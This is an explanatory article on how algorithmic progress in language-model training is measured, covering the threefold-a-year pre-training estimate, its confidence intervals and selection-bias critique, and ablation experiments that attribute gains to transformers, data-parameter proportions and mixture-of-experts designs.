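# Algorithmic progress in pre-training, post-training and reinforcement learning, and whether one annual rate can describe it

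## What an annual rate of algorithmic progress measures

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Researchers measure this training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications in a training run. Better methods and better training data reduce the number of operations needed. Cheaper chips don't count as algorithmic progress because they only lower the price of each operation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a page that collects the research organisation's work on the subject, counts algorithms, data quality and training techniques together, so some authors prefer the term software progress.

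Forecasts of AI often represent algorithmic progress as a single annual factor. A common value is 3, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated for pre-training alone. At that rate, a model that takes 9 units of compute to train this year would take 3 next year and 1 the year after. Quite a lot of policy depends on what exactly has fallen threefold, and for whom. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes estimates from 3 to 60 times a year and points out that any legal threshold for training compute has to come down as methods improve. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^24 after about 25 months at 3 times a year, or after about 7 months at 60 times a year.

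### The stages of training

A large language model is trained in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but often fails to do what a user asks.

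All training after that point goes by the name of post-training. Developers commonly begin it with fine-tuning on examples: the same kind of adjustment, on a much smaller set of texts that show the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the compute cost of the fine-tuning they surveyed at typically less than 1% of the original training run. Then comes reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score may come from checking a mathematical answer, from running a program's tests, or from another model that predicts which answers people prefer. (The 1% figure predates the "reasoning" models that appeared from late 2024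 on, and developers have spent far more than that on reinforcement learning for some of them.)

Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses each time it answers, and it is not counted in training compute. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before answering, which uses more inference compute per question and usually improves its scores on mathematics and programming.

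In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. This can happen at more than one stage of training, because the outputs can serve as pre-training text or as fine-tuning examples. In either case, the student learns from material that someone has already paid to generate with a larger model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Earlier improvements came largely from pre-training bigger models with more data and compute. A rate for pre-training alone therefore leaves out a growing share of the improvement.

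### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers convert algorithmic improvements into training compute because the improvements can lack a common unit. For example, one technique might raise a model's score on a mathematics test by ten points, while another cuts its errors in predicting text by a tenth.

Suppose a developer trains one model with an old method and 10^25 FLOP, then a second with a new method and the same compute, and the second scores higher. If the old method would have needed an estimated 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that higher score, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3, the ratio of the two amounts. Davidson and colleagues describe this calculation and require that every run use its compute as well as its method allows, because a badly proportioned old model would exaggerate the gain.

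In the simplest case, a threefold gain also means that the new method reaches the old result with a third of the compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method therefore has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what the old method would need to match it.

An annual rate of algorithmic progress appeals to forecasters because they can multiply it by the growth in hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, combines growth in compute per dollar (about 1.5 times a year), investment in hardware (about 2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency to get about 10 times more effective compute each year. The first two factors together roughly match the growth of the largest training runs, about 4 times a year, so the total implies an algorithmic factor of about 2.5. The paper also cites an estimate of 6 for modern models, which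 would raise the total to 24, so the forecast depends heavily on a factor that is poorly known.

The size of a gain always depends on the reference method, which is the old method in the example, and on the test used to compare the models. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Learning to use a calculator improves a model's arithmetic and perhaps little else, while more pre-training tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks.

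### The line that shifts to the left

Algorithmic progress is usually shown on a graph with capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis, as in Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). The old method appears as a rising straight line, and a better method moves the line to the left. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, shifting the line by a fixed distance divides the compute needed to reach any given capability by a fixed factor, called the compute-equivalent gain.

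The picture works only if the new line runs parallel to the old one. Write capability under the old method as a + b log C, where C is training compute, and under the new method as a′ + b′ log C. The gain g for a new-method run of size C is the factor by which the old method would need more compute to match it, and a little algebra gives

log g = (a′ − a)/b + (b′/b − 1) log C.

If the slopes are equal, the last term vanishes and the gain is a single number, the same for a university laboratory as for the largest company. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the run. With a slope only 10% steeper, a gain of 3 at 10^20 FLOP becomes about 9.5 at 10^25. A rate such as "threefold a year" would then be incomplete without the amount of compute it applies to. Equal slopes are an assumption that may not hold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson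 and colleagues (2025) found in small-scale experiments that the slopes for some important methods differ.

Researchers can also seldom observe the quality of a method directly. They estimate how much of the rise in capability is due to growth in training compute and attribute the rest to algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that labour and capital do not explain and that economists attribute to productivity. The remainder also includes the effect of anything the researchers left out of their compute count. If newer models score higher partly because they use more inference compute, that improvement can look like a saving in training compute.

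Distillation raises the same problem, because the measured gain depends on whether the teacher model's training is counted. According to figures cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only the student's training run gives a gain of more than thirtyfold. Counting both runs gives 103% of BERT's training compute, so there is no saving. The first count is correct for a developer who can use someone else's teacher, and the second for a developer who has to train the teacher first.

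### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The measure originated at OpenAI with Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took as their target the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012 (the right label among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of test images). They then trained later designs until each reached that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

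The factor of 44 is sensitive to the starting point. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the factor would have been 30 if training had stopped there. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, fitted a statistical model to the same field and found a halving about every 9 months, with a 95% interval from under 4 months to about 25. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months falls well within that interval, mostly because the interval is so wide.

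Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls after a model first reaches it. Researchers can measure it from existing models, using each model's release date, test score and training compute. Companies often don't disclose training compute, but outsiders can try to estimate it.

Frontier progress is the gain in the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute that comes from better methods. Measuring it requires knowing what the old method would have achieved at the new scale, and usually nobody has run that experiment. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they match the models of 2018. They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with an enormous budget, but dropped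 the idea because no one could observe the result. A footnote suggests having clever physicists and mathematicians work on the problem without access to modern results, but concedes that this would be very expensive. Epoch AI notes a similar problem for newer systems, since we can't tell from data on released models what would have happened if OpenAI had made GPT-4 ten times larger with the techniques of its day.

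The practical substitute is to train the old method at several affordable sizes, fit a line to the results and extend it. This is reasonable, and for most old methods it is the only way, but the answer depends on the line continuing across several orders of magnitude that nobody has tested.

The two rates can differ in either direction. Distillation speeds up catch-up because once one company has trained a strong model, others can match it with less compute. It does much less to advance the frontier. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, a student model can reach the same level with less, but distilling from that model doesn't give anyone a better model for the same 10^25 FLOP. Catch-up figures can also be too low, because they leave out the advance that first made a capability possible and start only once some model has achieved it. Hernandez and Brown give the example of Go, where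 scaling up an earlier game-playing network to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. They therefore thought 44 might be a serious underestimate.

Hernandez and Brown nevertheless used the catch-up figure as a stand-in for progress at the frontier. The compute of the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and image classifiers had become 25 times more efficient by then, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They marked this calculation as more speculative than the rest of their paper. The range of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window* also mixes two measures. Its low end concerns pre-training and its high end comes from catch-up among finished models, including their post-training, so the range is hard to read as uncertainty about a single quantity.

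### Who gets the benefit

Suppose the threefold fall is real and the lines are parallel. A developer with a third of last year's leading budget can now train a model that matches last year's leading model. The leader can use the same method in its own largest run to get a result that would previously have taken three times the compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. They conclude that capabilities spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead, unless performance reaches a ceiling.

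They assume in their basic model that every developer has the same methods, but they acknowledge that large companies may keep some advances private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tries to measure this. Shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while the compute developers needed for the same capability differed by up to 61 times. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 61 is the widest gap between any two developers and the 7.5 is common to all of them. Still, an annual rate based on shared methods is clearly inaccurate for some firms.

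Any figure such as threefold a year raises two questions. The first is whether one rate can combine gains from pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, since researchers measure these against different reference methods and on different tests. The second is whether every developer can obtain these gains, or whether some are available only to firms that can pay for the largest pre-training runs.

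## The estimate of threefold a year for pre-training

The commonly used estimate of threefold a year comes from a statistical fit to published results. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI or MIT, gathered the scores of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much of the improvement could be explained by bigger models and more training text. They attributed the rest to better methods. They ran no training experiments, so the estimate depends on the data they could find and the equation they fitted to it.

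### The models and the measure

Ho and colleagues found about 410 models in 226 papers with a score on at least one of three standard collections of text. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank consists mostly of newspaper text. They also needed each model's publication date, number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and amount of training text, and had the complete data for 231 models. The oldest are recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. The later ones are mostly transformers, the design from 2017 behind nearly all current language models. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because they expected such models to scale differently, so the estimate doesn't include gains from distillation.

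The score is the model's prediction loss, L. It is the average, over the test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if 20 tokens were equally likely to come next.

Ho and colleagues chose this measure for practical reasons. Researchers had reported perplexity on the same texts for many years, which made old and new models comparable, and the existing equations for how models improve with size describe loss. A programming test would have been closer to what people want from a model, but the recurrent networks of 2012 struggled to form coherent sentences and would all have scored zero. Ho told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that the approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics,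 which developers can tune models to perform.

Ho and colleagues also exclude all post-training improvements from their estimate, including better fine-tuning, prompts that make a model reason step by step, and methods that search through many candidate answers.

One weakness of measuring progress by loss on Wikipedia articles is that the loss falls when developers add Wikipedia to the training text. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this one change was equivalent to between three and four years of progress. To check whether the problem affected their result, they refitted the equation to only the roughly 85% of models that had trained on the benchmark's own training portion,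 and the result hardly changed.

### The fitted equation

The starting point is a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. DeepMind researchers published this one in 2022, and it goes by the name of their model Chinchilla. Ho and colleagues added two efficiency terms that grow with time:

L = E + A / (q_N · N)^α + B / (q_D · D)^β

q_N = exp(g_N · (Y − Y₀)) and q_D = exp(g_D · (Y − Y₀))

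Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of those two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow.

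Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The terms q_N and q_D represent the quality of the methods, and both equal 1 in the reference year. If q_D is 3 in a later year, a developer gets as much from one token as a developer in the reference year got from three. The growth rates g_N and g_D measure how fast each kind of efficiency improves.

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6ND. Better methods therefore increase effective compute at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years.

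The paper tests about 90 versions of this equation, each time leaving out a model, fitting the equation to the others and predicting the missing score. In the preferred version, E is set to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it, A and B differ between the three test texts, and the other constants are the same for all models. The fitted values are about −0.01 a year for g_N and about 1.27 a year for g_D. Taken literally, these values mean that developers learned to get far more out of their data but nothing more out of their parameters.

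The two rates are hard to estimate separately because they trade off against each other in the fit. In the paper's refits to resampled data, a higher value of one usually comes with a lower value of the other. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the gain from data to parameters. The sum of the two rates, which determines the overall annual rate, is much more stable.

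### From a halving time to 22,000-fold

The preferred equation gives a halving time of 6.1 months. Pooling the different versions of the equation gives 7.5 months, which is the source of the threefold rate. A year contains 12/7.5 = 1.6 halvings, and 2^1.6 is 3.03. The paper's abstract rounds the halving time to "approximately every 8 months", which would give a factor of 2.8 a year.

The long-run figure comes from the same calculation. The earliest model with known training compute dates from 2014, so Ho and colleagues extend the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Those 108 months contain 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000.

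Compounding makes the total very sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of exactly 8 months gives a total gain of about 12,000-fold, while the preferred equation's 6.1 months gives about 210,000-fold. The authors call the calculation naive and note that no comparison within their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They wouldn't expect to find one, since hardly anyone trained language models with very large amounts of compute in the early years.

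### The confidence interval and why it widened

Ho and colleagues released a first version in March 2024 with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The version they published at NeurIPS later that year has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI now gives that interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year, although Ho's essay labels it a 95% interval.

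The later version corrects errors found when the data were rechecked, which moved the results by less than the uncertainty already stated. It also combines one fit from each form of the equation, instead of the ten best performers in the prediction test, to give more weight to the possibility that the preferred form is wrong.

The headline also switched from the preferred equation's interval to the pooled one. The first version's 5 to 14 months came from the preferred equation alone, and the pooled interval in that version was already 1.5 to 17.6 months. In the final version the preferred equation gives 3.3 to 11.3 months, so the switch probably accounts for most of the apparent widening. The pooled interval is better to quote because nobody knows which equation is right.

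The fast end of the range isn't believable. If the compute needed halved every 2 months for nine years, efficiency would rise by a factor of about 10^16, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP would shrink to less than a second of work on a laptop. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of these values and report them for transparency. At the slow end, a halving time of 22 months gives a gain of only about thirtyfold over the same nine years.

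The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Many early developers trained on the same small text dozens or even hundreds of times, but the study counts each text once. Counting every pass shortens the preferred equation's halving time from 6.1 months to 3.0, which is about 16 times a year. When the study also assumed a single pass wherever a paper gave no number, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. The study gives good reasons for counting each text once, mainly that repeated text teaches a model less each time, but the choice changes the estimate by more than most of the disputes about the right annual rate.

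### How much came from compute and how much from methods

Training compute grew faster than efficiency. The paper estimates that compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, based on a doubling roughly every six months. (Nine years of six-month doublings would give about 260,000, so the million is a loose figure.) Multiplying a millionfold increase by the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency gives about 22 billion times more effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, compute accounts for about 58% of the total and better methods for 42%.

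*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* also divides up the improvement in the scores themselves. This is harder because the equation isn't linear, so the amount by which better methods reduce the loss depends on whether they are added before or after the extra compute. The paper uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, 60–95% of the improvement came from more compute and data, and 5–40% from better methods.

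The split depends heavily on which two models are compared. Better methods account for 44% of the gain between a 2012 recurrent network and an improved one from 2016, but 5% of the gain between a 2018 transformer and OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. The share fell because developers began to spend much more on compute around 2018. A comparison of rates before and after that date showed no sign that methods had begun to improve more slowly.

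The transformer stands out among individual methods. Ho and colleagues estimate its compute-equivalent gain over older designs at 9.6, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly a quarter of the nine-year gain, or about two years of progress at the average rate.

### What the equation takes for granted

In the equation, the quality of methods depends only on the date, so a leading company and a university group that publish on the same day have the same q_N and q_D. Ho calls this "clearly false" in his essay for Epoch AI.

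The growth rates are also constant, so the equation describes steady exponential improvement throughout the period. Ho and colleagues looked for a single change of pace by testing a split in the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate of progress was higher after every split, much higher for 2017 and only slightly higher for the others. They don't consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, and acknowledge having too little data to detect a modest one.

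Finally, the equation assumes that better methods multiply N and D by the same factor at every scale, which is the same as assuming parallel lines. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted the missing scores almost as well as the preferred equation, so the data aren't enough to tell whether the factor changes with scale.

The Chinchilla researchers had shown that developers were training models that were too large on too little text. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting the proportions reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022. This difference counts against the assumption. They also warn that some recent methods may bring little or no benefit in small models, and that their work is not compelling evidence that very small models can match much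 larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues later tested the 22,000-fold figure experimentally.

### Selection bias

The first of these assumptions can distort the annual rate itself. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the quality of methods is correlated with the amount of compute and data, a regression can't separate their effects.

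Suppose that methods really improve fourfold a year and that each doubling of effective compute adds one point to a model's score. Laboratory B has methods four times as efficient as laboratory A's and uses four times the compute.

| Laboratory and year | Training compute | Quality of methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first year | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, first year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, second year | 2 | 4 | 3 |
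| B, second year | 8 | 16 | 7 |

A researcher who sees the compute and the scores, but not the quality of the methods, compares the two laboratories in the same year. B has four times as much compute, or two doublings, and scores four points higher, so each doubling seems to be worth two points. Each year, both laboratories double their compute and gain three points. The researcher attributes two of those points to compute and the third to better methods. At two points per doubling, one point is worth half a doubling, so the researcher estimates that methods improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year, when the true factor is 4.

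The error can also make the estimated rate too high. If B's methods were only half as good as A's, B would score one point higher in the first year despite its extra compute. Each doubling would then seem to be worth half a point, and the same calculation would give a rate of 32 times a year.

Whitfill notes that the firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best engineers, which would make the published rate too low. But a firm with better methods may be able to lead the market with a modest training run and have no reason to pay for a bigger one. In that case, the published rate would be too high.

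Whitfill then simulated the problem with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. He set true progress at 45% a year and varied the correlation between a laboratory's methods and its dataset size. The regression gave 16.5% a year with a correlation of 0.5, and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. He says not to take the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much he let laboratories differ.

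His evidence that the estimate is in fact too high comes from the exponent β. Researchers who trained models of different sizes with one fixed method, which rules out selection bias, found a β of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Ten times the data cuts the data term of the loss by 57% with the first exponent and by 9% with the second. A fit that underestimates the effect of data must attribute more of the improvement to the passage of time. The estimated growth rate has β in its denominator, so to a first approximation it would be about nine times too high.

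Because the growth rate is in an exponent, making it nine times lower would reduce the threefold annual gain to about 1.13-fold and the 22,000-fold gain over nine years to threefold.

There are good reasons to doubt that the error is that large. Whitfill himself calls his argument very much a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the range of model sizes in their data. They point out that OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, which also came from controlled experiments, has a compute exponent close to theirs. The higher exponent also comes from an equation with a floor E and describes only the loss above that floor, so an exponent for the whole loss will be smaller.

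Ho and colleagues also made a cruder check that doesn't use the exponent. They tracked how much compute later models used to reach two fixed levels of performance. The compute halved about every 12 months for one level and every 17 months for the other, an efficiency gain of 1.6 to 2 times a year. Each trend relies on a handful of models, and the choice of level affects the result. Both gains are smaller than threefold a year, but the halving times are still far shorter than the more than five years that a ninefold correction would imply.

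Ho accepts the criticism, and in his essay for Epoch AI he calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, which Ho says made little difference to the numbers. Ho still thinks that software progress of several times a year is likely, partly because other methods, including the 2025 estimates from whole models, also give high rates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. Whitfill argues that the same bias affects almost every attempt to infer progress from models that laboratories chose to build. He recommends experiments in which researchers assign the methods and the compute themselves.

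## Experiments that split the pre-training gain into single innovations

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues one innovation at a time. They trained small language models with and without certain improvements, measured how the differences changed with compute, and extrapolated the results to the training runs of 2023. They can explain a gain of about 3,360-fold, nearly all of it from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. The paper's current version revises many figures from the first version of November 2025. Posts such as the summary by MIT FutureTech, their laboratory, still quote the older figures, as does *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

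### Removing one component at a time

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse the system performs. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced each component in turn with an older equivalent and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. They tried at least three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, for each version.

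A loss of 5.3 is a very easy target, equivalent to a perplexity of about 200.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (a simple function applied inside each layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalisation (a rescaling of the numbers inside the network) | After each step | Before each step | 1.87 |
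| Type of normalisation | Layernorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

These improvements are useful, but none comes close to explaining a factor in the thousands. Multiplying their individual gains would overstate their combined effect.

Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer", close to the 2017 design, by reverting the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and learning-rate schedule at once. If the gains from the individual changes multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. From the recurrent networks that preceded transformers to the modern transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

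Their explanation is that the parts of a modern design depend on one another. Putting one old part into it hurts performance more than the same part did in the old design, where the other parts suited it, so an ablation overstates the new part's contribution.

The shortfall depends on how the gain is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from comparing curves fitted through models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7 and 5.9. By that measure, the four later improvements would lose only about a quarter of their predicted gain, while the shortfall for the whole step would be somewhat larger.

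An earlier set of experiments found much less interference. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster implementation of the transformer's attention step gave a combined gain of 3.5, compared with the 3.6 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. In the larger model, the combined gain was 1.8, compared with a predicted 1.9. Multiplying separate gains therefore predicts the combined gain fairly well for some sets of methods and badly for others, which makes it hard to calculate an annual rate from a list of innovations.

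### Transformers against LSTMs

Since the gains at small scale left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, Gundlach and colleagues looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained modern transformers and Retro Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 million to about 20 million. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the type of recurrent network that the transformer replaced. They trained all the models on the same collection of web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each family.

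For each family they fitted the equation

L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the floor that no model can get below. A larger α means that the rest of the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Family | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM has a clearly smaller exponent than the modern transformer, so its relative compute requirement grows as the target loss falls. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

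A single number can't describe a gain like this, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function f(C). A model trained with the old method on C operations performs as well as one trained with the new method on C/f(C) operations. If both methods follow curves of the form above, setting their losses equal gives

f(C) = k · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where k is a constant. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. Getting an LSTM from a loss of 5.3 to 4.4 takes about a hundred times more compute. That is two tenfold steps, which is why the gain rises from 7.9 to 29.

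The modern and retro transformers have similar exponents, and switching the optimiser from AdamW to SGD barely changed the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat those gains as constant. That is reasonable for runs this small, but a slight difference in exponent matters over a long extrapolation. If the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the gain from the four later improvements would roughly double between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP.

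### The ratio of data to parameters

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide training compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) for a bigger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. The Chinchilla researchers found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced the earlier advice to experiments on small models, a parameter count that left out part of the model, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

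Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without running an experiment. They assumed the Chinchilla equation is correct, put the 2020 proportions into it, and worked out how much compute a well-proportioned run would need to reach the same loss.

At 10^22 FLOP, the 2020 formula gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The Chinchilla equation gives a best split of about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. With that split, a developer could match the 41-billion-parameter model using about 3.4 times less compute.

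The gain is close to 1 at 10^19 FLOP, where the two recommendations nearly agree, and reaches about 7 at 10^23. It grows because a developer who follows the 2020 formula adds text so slowly that the shortage of data comes to dominate the loss. (The formula also gives a gain of more than 2 at 10^16 FLOP, so the gain first shrinks with scale and then grows.)

These figures apply to a developer who followed the 2020 formula exactly. Ho and colleagues estimate that better proportions gave a gain of only 1.6 times even at the scale of PaLM, so the formula may overstate the practical gain.

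### Rebuilding the total for 2023

The gain depends on compute, so Gundlach and colleagues need a typical amount of compute for 2023 before they can compare it with the 22,000. They use roughly 10^22 FLOP, which they take from a trend line through notable AI models.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, with the 2020 proportions | 352 | 72% |
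| 2020 proportions to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The constant 2.6 comes mainly from an estimate for mixture-of-experts models, discussed below, and from the small combined gain of the later transformer improvements.

The fitted curves are enough to check the first two rows. At 10^22 FLOP, the Retro Transformer's curve is 0.83 above the floor. The LSTM's curve reaches that level only at about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gain is about 1,300-fold. This gain already includes the Chinchilla change, because the early transformer in the comparison balances model size and training data well. Dividing by 3.7 for that change leaves about 352. If 3.7 is too high, 352 is too low by the same factor, and the total doesn't change.

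The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and many small innovations could account for the difference. They left tokenisers out of the total because it is hard to compare the losses of models that use different ones. However, they cite a finding that an inefficient tokeniser can raise training costs by 68%.

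Neither the remaining factor of 6.5 nor the closeness of the two totals means much, because the 22,000 is very uncertain and the 3,360 depends on the choice of 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2023 used closer to 10^25 FLOP. At that scale the same curves, even with the constant gains unchanged, give a total of about 32,000, which is more than the 22,000 they are supposed to explain.

### Gains that Gundlach and colleagues may have misjudged

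A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It can therefore have a very large number of parameters while using few operations per token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues didn't train any mixture-of-experts models, because these are hard to study at small scale. They instead used the literature to put the gain over dense models at no more than twofold, and assumed it was constant.

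For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grew steadily with compute, and the team's fitted equation predicted a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency at 10^22 FLOP for a good design. They tested this prediction with a model that has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, while using about a seventh of the compute.

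Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from August 2026, uses this result to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much progress depends on scale. If mixture of experts contributes a factor of 7 instead of 2, the total gain rises to nearly 12,000 and the unexplained factor falls below 2. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the newer designs may well be scale-dependent but came after the period they studied. The count of operations also leaves out the memory and communication that so many parameters require.

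Other gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compares ten optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Many published claims of larger speed-ups came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW.

Sanderson and colleagues found that some gains rose with model size and others fell. They divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, which pay off mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. Two compute-dependent methods, both of which simplify attention, harmed the smaller model, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67, where 1 is break-even. In the larger model they came close to breaking even, at 0.96 and 0.93. But the combined gain of the three compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 in the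 smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one, so calling them "independent" is too strong. The experiments can't establish how any of these gains would change with larger models or longer training, because they covered only two model sizes and stopped after 50,000 steps, when full training takes about 600,000.

### The same models, improving by 63% or not at all

When a gain depends on scale, the annual rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues show this with an imaginary series of models. Every model is a modern transformer with mixture of experts, and the method never improves, but training compute grows at the historical rate of about 4.2 times a year.

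The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs. If the gain is 1,000 in the first year, it is 1,630 in the second and about 2,660 in the third. Against dense transformers, the gain is 2 every year, so the growth rate is 0%. Against transformers with the 2020 proportions, the growth rate changes over time.

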